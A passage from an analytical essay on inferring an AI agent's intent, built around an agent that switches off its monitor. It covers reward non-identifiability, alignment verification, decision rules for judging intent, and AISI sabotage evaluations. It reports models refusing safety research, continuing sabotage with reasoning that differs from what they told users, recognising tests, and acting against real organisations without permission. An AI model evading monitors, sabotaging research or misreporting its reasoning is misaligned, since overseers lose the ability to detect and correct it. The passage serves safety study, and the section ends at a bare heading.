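Suppose an agent switches the monitor off when this saves four minutes and leaves it on when switching it off would save only one. As before, w is the value it puts on a saved minute and m the value it puts on being unmonitored. An observer who assumes competence can conclude that m lies between −4w and −w, which satisfies the safety constraint m ≤ 0. The values w = 1 and m = −3 fit, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other readings, which are available for any policy:

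- *The indifferent agent.* Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner returns the observed policy regardless. It switches the monitor off on some jobs and not on others, but wants nothing.
- *The agent that is greedy for exactly what it did.* Its reward is 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It wants to switch the monitor off on four-minute jobs and to leave it on for one-minute jobs, and cares about neither time nor privacy.
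- *The anti-rational agent.* Its reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It dislikes everything it does and does it every time.

The reversal in the last reading works on sensible readings too. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the two pairs produce the same policy. Reversing w = 1 and m = −3 gives an agent that wants slow jobs and no monitor, but always takes the option it values less:

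| Time saved by switching off | Value of switching off if w = 1, m = −3 | Takes the better option | Value of switching off if w = −1, m = 3 | Takes the worse option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 1 | Off | −1 | Off |
| 1 minute | −2 | On | 2 | On |

The reversed agent violates the constraint. The earlier calculation for a noisily rational agent has the same gap, since its conclusion that m was negative depends on β, the agent's degree of rationality, being positive. If β were negative, the same twenty actions would show that m was positive.

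The monitor example has required w ≥ 0 from the start, which excludes an agent that likes slow jobs, but this requirement is itself an assumption about what agents want. It also doesn't exclude a less peculiar agent with w = 1 and m = 3 that reads the monitor's status backwards. This agent thinks it is unmonitored when the monitor is on, and that flipping the switch will start the monitoring. It flips the switch to save four minutes, because 4 − 3 is positive, but not to save one. Its record looks like that of an agent that values oversight, even though it wants to escape oversight.

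### Why simplicity doesn't remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring short descriptions does not exclude readings this contrived. If a planner and reward function fit the policy π, running the planner on the reward function produces π, so the pair can't be much shorter to describe than π itself. The three contrived readings come close to this minimum because they need hardly anything beyond the policy. The indifferent one, for instance, is just "ignore the reward and do π".

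As an invented example, suppose the instruction to run a planner on a reward function takes 10 bits and the instruction to ignore the reward takes 20. Then any planner-reward pair that fits the policy is at most 10 bits shorter than the policy, and the indifferent reading is at most 20 bits longer than the policy. The indifferent reading is therefore at most 30 bits longer than the shortest reading.

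Thirty bits can matter, because a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit could make the indifferent reading up to a billion times less likely. So the argument works only if the reading that people find reasonable is also much longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and defend this informally. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable account of what they want has to specify how large this bias is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. An account that settles all this contains information that isn't in the policy.

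The conjecture is plausible for people but less clearly true of machines. If engineers build an agent around an explicit reward function and a search for the best action, the shortest description of its policy may be that function and search. The "indifferent" reading's description of π would then contain the real reading. It isn't clear whether a trained language model is more like such an agent or more like a person in this respect.

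The reversed reading doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing "take the highest" to "take the lowest" and flipping the signs of w and m adds at most a few bits to the description, so an observer who favors simpler explanations has almost no reason to prefer m = −3 to m = 3.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising computing time doesn't rule out contrived readings. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the indifferent agent, whose reward function is the simplest possible, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy agent, whose planner is trivial. Kosoy's rule counts against the indifferent and anti-rational readings, but only because it favours goals that the agent serves well, which means assuming the agent is competent.

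This result depends on the description language. It would be false in a language designed so that the reasonable reading is the single character "0" and every other reading is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest number have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

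### How costly a wrong guess can be

Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with machines that infer what a person wants and then act on it. They measure the damage from a wrong inference by *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would have achieved for the person's true reward function and what the machine's policy achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy a machine chooses, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest regret possible. Suppose a machine has to turn a user's monitor on or off, and each setting is worth between −1 and 1 to the user. If it picks "on" and the user values "on" at −1 and "off" at 1, the regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, the average regret is at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less. So a machine that knows everything the user would ever do, but assumes nothing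 about how the user plans, can't guarantee a better result than a coin toss.

### What this means for charity

An agent that switches the monitor off on every job may be competent and want to escape oversight (w = 0, m = 1), or it may want oversight (w = 0, m = −1) and choose wrongly every time. These two agents act identically in every environment. An observer who assumes the agent is competent would favour the harmful aim, and one who assumes its aims are good would favour the faulty planner. No further action could count against either explanation.

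Few people would take the second agent seriously, because they expect errors to have causes and limits. Investigators who presume a mistake until tests rule it out rely on this expectation. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking about its shortcut in the third person, they assumed that a model that had misunderstood its task would show the same misunderstanding in its answer. That assumption about the planner is reasonable, but the investigators had to make it before they could interpret the answer.

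### Adding assumptions on purpose

Armstrong and Mindermann propose looking for the weakest normative assumptions that work. They consider the assumption of noisy rationality too strong, because people's errors are systematic, and the assumption of simplicity too weak. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and irrationality, and that their judgments often agree. Since observation alone can't produce this agreement, people must share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour.

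In the monitor example, four modest assumptions are enough to show that m isn't positive:

- The agent takes the option it values more in preference to the other.
- It plans in the same way from one job to the next.
- It knows how long each job takes and whether the monitor is on.
- It wants something, and what it wants concerns minutes and monitoring, not particular acts.

Without the first assumption, we cannot rule out the anti-rational agent, and without the third, we cannot rule out the agent that reads the status backwards. For a trained program, these assumptions need support from something other than common sense about people.

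### Modelling particular biases

Observers can also list the errors they think likely and infer the agent's wants and errors together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue whatever is nearby. Their agent divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. It may set off for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and stop there instead. An agent that has the same bias but anticipates it takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

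The program assigns a probability to each combination of wants, beliefs, bias and noise. When an agent chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without the bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is too close to even to show that people make the same inference. Another experiment gave better evidence. Its 120 participants had already seen the agent favour the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of its route.

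The method assumes that the agent's real error is on the list. It also rules out an anti-rational agent without evidence, because the noise setting only ranges from random choice to perfect choice. Because Evans and colleagues check the program's answers against human judgement, the program can at best reproduce assumptions that people already share. They acknowledge that the field needs another standard.

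An observer who assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one who assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late after several sleepless nights. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, when the student had underestimated the work.

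*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an observer with the wrong model of the agent's decisions still gets a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. Small errors in the model may do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that misjudging how random an expert is only rescales the inferred reward. It also shows that the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the expert does, provided that a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. This guarantee doesn't help with an anti-rational agent, because the reward that best explains its behaviour is the opposite of its own.

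A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole moves away from it regardless of the rewards beyond it, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing its location.

### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by training a neural network to imitate the agent's planner. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments, which they call a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. Even this assumption doesn't rule out the reversed reading, because an agent could consistently act against its own goals. They therefore tested two further assumptions separately. One is that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some tasks, and the other is that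 the agent is close to optimal.

The researchers simulated twelve agents in grid worlds with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and six were noisy versions of these. The program inferred the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the agents' moves after the walls changed.

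| Method | Share of true reward, average of all agents | Moves predicted correctly, optimal agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume it is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start with an optimal planner, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Adjust them together without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

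The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without an assumption about the planner, the program learned almost nothing about the agents' aims, yet it predicted the optimal agent's moves better than any other method in the table. An observer who chose the inferred aim that best predicted this agent's moves would therefore have chosen the worst one.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner. For the optimal agent, an exact model recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with about 87 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, the loss from approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the planner, and they recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases. They tested only simulated agents on simple tasks.

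*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but learns to infer rewards from behaviour without a separate model of the planner. Like Reddy and colleagues' work on false beliefs, these methods are hard to apply to an AI agent that may not have adopted the aim it was given.

### Whether skill rules out the reversed reading

An agent that seems to succeed at thousands of different tasks could still be anti-rational, because calling its results successes assumes that it wanted them. A chess program that wins every game may want to win and play well, or want to lose and play terribly. Training doesn't settle which is true, because it rewards behaviour, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

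The reply is somewhat plausible as a claim about how such systems arise. A program needs as much knowledge and search to find the worst move every time as to find the best one, and it is hard to see why training would produce that ability with a reversed aim. An observer should therefore probably give such planners a low prior probability, P(p) in the earlier formula.

Skill is also evidence against ordinary mistakes, if the agent plans the same way across tasks. An agent that has handled background processes correctly on a thousand jobs is less likely to have mistaken the monitor for a stray process on the next one. But it could still be prone to errors only with monitors, just as people can have biases limited to one kind of task.

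### An experiment with assigned values

Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much of an agent's outlook can be inferred from its actions when the right answer is known. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks, called "belief systems", from Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The characters met moral dilemmas and found items they could take or leave.

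Filtering left 10,338 games with about 1.2 million recorded steps. The researchers trained classifiers on 70 percent of the games and tested them on held-out games.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | 98–100% | 25% |
| Belief system | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| Both together | 34.0% | 2.8% |

Evil characters were easier to identify than good ones, with average scores of 43.0 and 30.5 percent. Starace and Soule explain that betrayal and exploitation are distinctive, whereas a character may help someone out of kindness, duty or calculation. Raising the share of the dungeon devoted to moral dilemmas from 30 to 81 percent improved a simpler classifier's score only from 19.2 to 23.0 percent.

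These results suggest that an agent's goals can be inferred from its actions much better than the values behind those goals, but the study's design may explain part of the gap. The researchers kept only games in which a character scored at least 0.7 for consistency with its profile, and the scoring was sometimes odd. For example, a chaotic evil character who reported a warden's abuse of prisoners scored 0.9. If the assigned outlook had little effect on what a character did, no classifier could have inferred it from the character's actions. Starace and Soule also acknowledge that Llama's safety training may have affected how it played evil characters.

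The high accuracy for motivations also depended on which model played the characters. With other models, the same classifiers identified the motivation in only 59 to 64 percent of games, and their accuracy on belief systems fell to between 11 and 22 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to differences in how the models worded a question that the character asked before each move, which the classifiers also received as input. More importantly, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so the experiment measures how well an observer does after someone else has supplied the link between values and behaviour. It doesn't test whether an observer could tell a bad aim from a faulty planner.

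### What would settle the question for one agent

An observer who suspects an error should say exactly what the error is, and then correct it. The agent described earlier wants to escape the monitor but reads its status backwards (w = 1, m = 3). If the observer convinces it that the monitor is on, it will switch the monitor off on both jobs, including the one where this saves only one minute. An agent that values oversight (w = 1, m = −3) will carry on as before. Correction can also clear an agent that switches the monitor off after mistaking it for a stray process. If the agent stops once it learns what the monitor does, the act was probably a mistake.

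The test works only if the agent believes the correction and uses it competently. The agent might also stop because it realises someone is watching, so the observer should check its behaviour on later jobs where it has no reason to expect scrutiny. The observer can check whether the agent uses corrections sensibly on tasks where its aim is not in doubt, but has to justify treating that aim as known. No series of tests can rule out the possibility that the agent's planner is reversed in every situation, including when it responds to corrections. To reject that possibility, the observer needs a reason to think that nothing in the agent's design or training would have produced such a planner.

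The remaining option is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who must call or fold against an opponent. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, which is consistent with either aim. If she wants the money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win, and if she wants to flatter him, she has judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write out both decision procedures as short programs, and readers can see which one estimates her chances from the cards and which from her opponent's behaviour. But they can see this only because the variables have names such as "card estimate". With a brain or a neural network, the observer would first have to work out what each internal quantity stands for.

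## How an inferred intent is checked against a safety constraint

When some of the intents that fit an agent's actions satisfy the safety constraint and others violate it, the observer needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. Three are worth considering:

- *The lenient rule*: pass the agent if at least one plausible intent that fits its actions is safe.
- *The strict rule*: pass the agent only if every plausible intent that fits is safe.
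- *The threshold rule*: pass the agent if the probability that its intent is unsafe is low enough.

In the monitor example, w is the value the agent puts on a saved minute, m is the value it puts on being unmonitored, and the constraint is m ≤ 0. Suppose the agent switches the monitor off, which saves four minutes. It may be in a hurry (w = 1, m = 0), which satisfies the constraint, or it may want to escape the monitor (w = 0, m = 1), which violates it. The agent passes under the lenient rule because one possible intent is safe, and fails under the strict rule because the other is unsafe.

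Both verdicts depend on what the observer counts as plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the observer allows every possible planner, every aim fits every record of actions. Every agent would then pass under the lenient rule and fail under the strict one, whatever it did.

The lenient rule is hard to fail, even when the observer assumes the agent is competent. If the job takes 6 minutes either way and the agent still switches the monitor off, the observer can infer only that m ≥ 0, and an agent with m = 0 might switch it off out of indifference. The strict rule is demanding, but a competent agent can pass by leaving the monitor on when switching it off would save one minute, since that rules out a positive m.

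### Putting a probability on bad intent

The threshold rule needs numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose 1 percent of agents like this one want to be unmonitored, and these switch the monitor off in 90 percent of runs. Agents with safe intents do so in 5 percent of runs, mostly to save time. Out of 10,000 agents, 100 have the unsafe intent and 90 of those switch the monitor off. So do 495 of the other 9,900. The probability that an agent has the unsafe intent, given that it switched the monitor off, is therefore

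90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

Next, the observer gives the agent a job that takes 6 minutes either way, and it switches the monitor off again. Agents with the unsafe intent still do this 90 percent of the time, but the others have nothing to gain and do it only 2 percent of the time. Each observation multiplies the odds of bad intent by the ratio of the two probabilities:

(1/99) × (0.9/0.05) × (0.9/0.02) ≈ 8.2.

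Odds of 8.2 to 1 are a probability of about 89 percent. The result also depends on the starting figure, which expresses how much charity about aims the observer extends:

| Probability of bad intent at the start | After the first switch-off | After a second, with no time to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 15% | 89% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |

The calculation also treats the two acts as independent once we know whether the intent is safe, which may be wrong. Some agents with safe intents have a trained habit of killing background processes, so an agent that has done this once is likely to do it again. If half of the safe agents that switched the monitor off the first time would do so again, the 0.02 becomes 0.5 and the final figure is 25 percent instead of 89 percent.

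Suppose the agent leaves the monitor on in the second test. If agents with the unsafe intent can't recognise a test, only 10 percent of them would do this, compared with 98 percent of other agents, and the probability of bad intent falls from 15 percent to about 2 percent. But if they always recognise tests and then act exactly as a safe agent would, both figures are 98 percent, and the probability stays at 15 percent however many tests the agent passes. If half of the agents with the unsafe intent can do this, no number of clean results will bring the probability below about 8 percent.

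### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show how to design a test for the strict rule. They compare it to a driving test, because the tester writes one short set of questions and can give it to any agent. An agent with policy π′ is *ε-value aligned* with the tester's reward function R if

V*_R(s) − V^π′_R(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

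The left side is the regret that Armstrong and Mindermann use, measured from state s. The tester looks for the shortest test that keeps two error rates within chosen limits: the chance that a misaligned agent passes and the chance that an aligned agent fails. Exact verification sets both ε and the chance of passing a misaligned agent to zero.

To make exact verification possible, Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is perfectly rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the tester's. The tester then builds the test in four steps:

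1. Find the best policy under the tester's own reward function.
2. In each state, pair every best action a with every worse action b, and calculate the difference between the features they lead to, Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b). These totals discount later features.
3. Make each difference a row of a matrix Δ, and drop the redundant rows.
4. Pass the agent if Δr′ > 0, where r′ is the list of weights in its reward function.

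Each row requires the agent to strictly prefer a best action to a worse one. If ties were enough, an agent with a reward of zero everywhere would pass the check, even though it might take any action.

Suppose the tester would rather keep the monitor on than save four minutes. Switching it off saves 4 minutes and adds 1 unit of being unmonitored, so the row is (−4, −1) and the agent passes if −4w − m > 0. This condition is stricter than m ≤ 0. The agent with w = 1 and m = −3 fails it because, although it places some value on oversight, it would still switch the monitor off. To check the sign of m alone, the tester could ask the agent to choose between two 6-minute jobs, one monitored and one not.

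Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible if the tester can ask for the agent's weights, its reward in particular states, the values it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between paths. In a small grid world with a goal and some water, two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent. One checked that the agent would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather wander than enter the water. In a driving simulator, the best tests, one with only six questions, classified every agent correctly when a program with a known reward function played the tester. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 percent accurate.

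Checking an aim can also take fewer experiments than inferring it. Amin and Singh's observer needed more experiments as the number of states grew. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment, and see the agent's whole policy in it, needs only two environments to check for approximate alignment. The test result applies to every environment with the same states and the tester's same reward function.

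These guarantees do not hold if the tester can only watch what the agent does. An agent that picks between a right and a wrong action at random will pick the right one ten times in a row on average once in 1,024 attempts, so no finite number of observed actions can rule out such an agent. The proofs also assume that the agent answers truthfully, but an agent that wants to escape its monitor has a good reason to say it would prefer the monitored job.

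### Proving that an agent never chooses what it believes is unsafe

If engineers have written an agent's beliefs and goals into its program explicitly, they can check its decisions without asking it anything. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, do this by *model checking*, in which a program works through every possible run of a system and checks whether a logical statement holds in all of them. Engineers would normally check

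□ ¬bad,

which means that nothing bad ever happens. For a robot or a satellite, that requires an accurate model of the outside world. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad,

where B stands for "the agent believes". The checking program gives the agent every possible combination of sensor reports, so the engineers don't have to predict which ones the world will produce. If the check succeeds, the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes is unsafe. This guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects, which the engineers have to analyse separately.

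For example, an agent's program might allow it to terminate any slow process unless it believes the process is a monitor. The check would confirm that the agent never knowingly terminates a monitor, even if it often mistakes monitors for stray processes. The method can therefore rule out misalignment in an agent that may still make mistakes.

The formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad happens. This is stricter than Dennis and colleagues' paraphrase, that the agent never believes something bad happens, because an agent with no opinion about whether its action is harmful satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula. Engineers who want the agent to check before it acts should keep the formula.

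A language model has no list of beliefs and goals for a checking program to inspect, so this method can't be applied to one directly.

### Auditing a language model's objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over the reward functions that might explain a language model's text. They took a model and a copy that they had trained to write less toxic text, and gave both the same prompts. They treated each pair of replies as evidence that the trained copy prefers its own reply, o⁺, to the original model's, o⁻. The reward for a text o is θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that represents the text and θ is the unknown list of weights. The estimate has three parts:

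- The *prior* gives every weight a normal distribution around zero, so that no feature starts out more important than another.
- The *likelihood* is the noisy choice model. The probability of preferring o⁺ is 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])), where α plays the role of the degree of rationality.
- The *posterior* combines the two by Bayes' rule. A wide posterior means that many reward functions still fit.

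Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The inferred reward ranked 75 percent of the pairs correctly for a model with about a billion parameters and 77 percent for one with eight billion. When they repeated the audit with helpfulness as the goal, it ranked about 73 percent correctly for both models.

Keeping the whole distribution of inferred rewards helped find where the inferred aim couldn't be trusted. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, then tried to tell the affected replies from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread of the inferred rewards scored between 0.86 and 0.88. A classifier that measured only the replies' toxicity scored between 0.55 and 0.58.

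They also used the inferred reward to train the original model. After two or more rounds of evidence, this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. With only one round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". An audit counts as successful if training on the inferred reward and training on the true reward give similar results, but a real auditor doesn't have the true reward to make this comparison.

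An auditor could apply the threshold rule to such a posterior by measuring what share of it violates the constraint. This works only if the posterior is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Five rounds produced a far narrower posterior than one round, but accuracy was 75.2 percent with five rounds and 76.0 percent with one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. If both versions used the same pairs, the extra certainty came from the researchers' approximation, not from the evidence.

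The auditor would also have to express "being unmonitored" in terms of the features. Bou and colleagues studied only single replies from fairly small models, and they used another model to supply the true reward.

### How the UK AI Security Institute reaches its findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has to evaluate systems whose objectives nobody can write down. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as much harder than testing capabilities, because evaluators must find out whether a model will misbehave, not just whether it can.

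*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the users and produced the results of the assistant's commands. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, its method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant's own model or a different one.

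A language model graded the transcripts, using a description of good work and likely sabotage for each scenario, and flagged a small number. People reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and judged all of these to be false alarms. In most, the tested model had given reasonable grounds for doing less than its best. Souly and colleagues' best guess, which applies the presumption of a mistake, is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, although they can't completely rule out sabotage. The result also depends on the grader, because people might never see a sabotage attempt that the grader missed, and the researchers had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on.

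Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, but experiments count against self-protection as their main motive. Refusals didn't fall overall when the research concerned a different model, though they did fall when the researchers replaced the safety goals with ordinary ones, such as improving a model's mathematics. A model might still have been protecting itself if it expected the other model to replace it.

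Souly and colleagues also measured how well the models could recognise a test. When the simulation used ordinary tasks from AISI's own work, the best model could tell it from real use only 62 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The models did much better with the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned first, and Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

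AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of 297 scenarios with four newer Claude models, none of which started any sabotage. If the scenarios were a random sample of real work, and the models behaved the same in tests as elsewhere, zero cases in 297 would suggest a true rate below about 1 percent. AISI doesn't claim this, because the tests covered a limited range of situations and all four models could reliably recognise the scenarios when asked.

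AISI also gave the models a task history in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65 percent of cases. The rate was 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Under the threshold rule, these results should raise the probability of bad intent only if models that would start sabotage are also more likely to continue it, which AISI considers plausible but unproven.

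Souly and colleagues describe their results as "initial evidence against" a tendency to sabotage research. In effect, they apply the threshold rule without giving a number for the probability or the threshold. That is reasonable when nobody knows the starting probability, but a company deciding whether to use the model must then choose both numbers itself.

### Whether outcomes can show misalignment

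*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention beforehand, people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes an unfalsifiable explanation for every failure.

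Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence cases, where the law judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. Imagine an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great damage to society, a judge who considered only the results would have to call that system misaligned, even if it had done exactly what its users wanted.

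The best reply is to fix the target in advance, as Großmann also recommends. In the monitor example, the observer sets the constraint m ≤ 0 before the agent acts, then looks at what the agent chose and knew. If a disk failure destroys the audit record, that is no evidence about m. If the agent switches the monitor off and the monitor restarts by itself, no record is lost, but the evidence about m is as strong as if the monitor had stayed off. Brown and colleagues' tester also decides on the right answers before the test, and Dennis and colleagues' engineers define "bad" before they run the check.

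This reply doesn't help when the user's wishes were unclear from the start. If nobody told the agent whether the monitor mattered, an observer can still estimate m but can't say that the agent knowingly defied its user.

Großmann also cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that a finite set of observations can't generally certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. This is a serious problem for satisfying the strict rule by testing a language model. It matters less for the threshold rule, which requires only that bad intent be improbable.

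### Which mistake costs more

Under the threshold rule, the right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If p is the probability of bad intent, an observer who wants to minimise the expected cost should stop the agent when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false acquittal).

If missing bad intent is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for stopping an agent is a 1/6, or about 17 percent, probability of bad intent, so an agent at 15 percent keeps running. If it is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is about 5 percent, and the observer should stop the agent.

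False acquittals have already happened. After its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026 in which agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, so these runs don't show how often the models would do this in normal use. But Großmann points out that even a very low rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times.

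False alarms can also do harm. In the invented example, 85 of every 100 agents that switch the monitor off once have a safe intent. Stopping them all would lose a lot of useful work, and retraining them not to want to escape monitoring would not fix the real cause, which is that they are in a hurry. People may also start to ignore alarms if most turn out to be false.

The lenient rule is defensible when other safeguards limit the harm from wrongly judging an agent's intent to be safe. For example, if the agent can't terminate any process without the user's approval, giving it the benefit of the doubt risks little. But almost any record of actions is consistent with some safe intent, so the rule is a poor basis for giving an agent powers whose misuse nobody could undo.

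The strict rule makes sense when a single failure would be irreversible and a safe agent has a realistic chance of passing. A program with explicit beliefs and goals may have that chance, and so may an agent that the observer can test in many situations and has good reason to consider competent. For a large language model, the rule currently amounts to a ban. A ban may be right for some uses, but people should then argue for it directly, since no test result could lift it.

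The threshold rule suits most other decisions, provided the observer has some basis for the likelihoods, such as results from models that researchers built to have a known intent. The observer should repeat the calculation with several starting probabilities. If the verdict changes with the starting probability, another well-chosen test will usually help more than debating which one is right. The response can also depend on the calculated probability of the intent. At 15 percent, the observer might require approval before the agent touches the monitor, and at 89 percent, the observer might shut the agent down.

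## Whether reasoning traces and internal states settle what actions leave open

An agent may switch off its monitor to save time or to avoid being watched, but the way it reaches the decision should differ. To save time, it has to compare running times, while to avoid being watched, it has to work out whether anything is recording it. An observer who could see how the agent decided might be able to tell which goal it had, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player.

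If the agent is a language model, the observer can read its chain of thought or record its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers the chain of thought, because a complete policy includes every word the model would write. The proof doesn't cover activations, because two networks can have the same policy but compute it in different ways. But to use activations, the observer has to find out what they represent.

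### What a chain of thought can show

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should monitor models' reasoning for an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and such monitoring may not remain possible. Their case is strongest when a plan is too complicated for a model to form without writing out its reasoning, because some trace of the plan should then appear in the text.

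A reasoning trace is most useful as a source of hypotheses, since many methods of inferring goals can only choose from a list of candidates. Without the agents' reasoning, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack might never have thought to list "find out how the scorer detects cheating" as a possible goal.

Reasoning text can also show how far to trust a clean test result. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The models did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real coding sessions examined.

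The text is weaker as proof, because the reasons a model gives can differ from the ones it acts on, as with Kimi's funding emails. In a 2025 experiment that Exame also describes, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. An omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, though. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint were faithful by other measures.

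Researchers can also test a reasoning trace by changing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, the model probably didn't depend on that step. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Young found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 open-weight models, and training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

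### Why monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra

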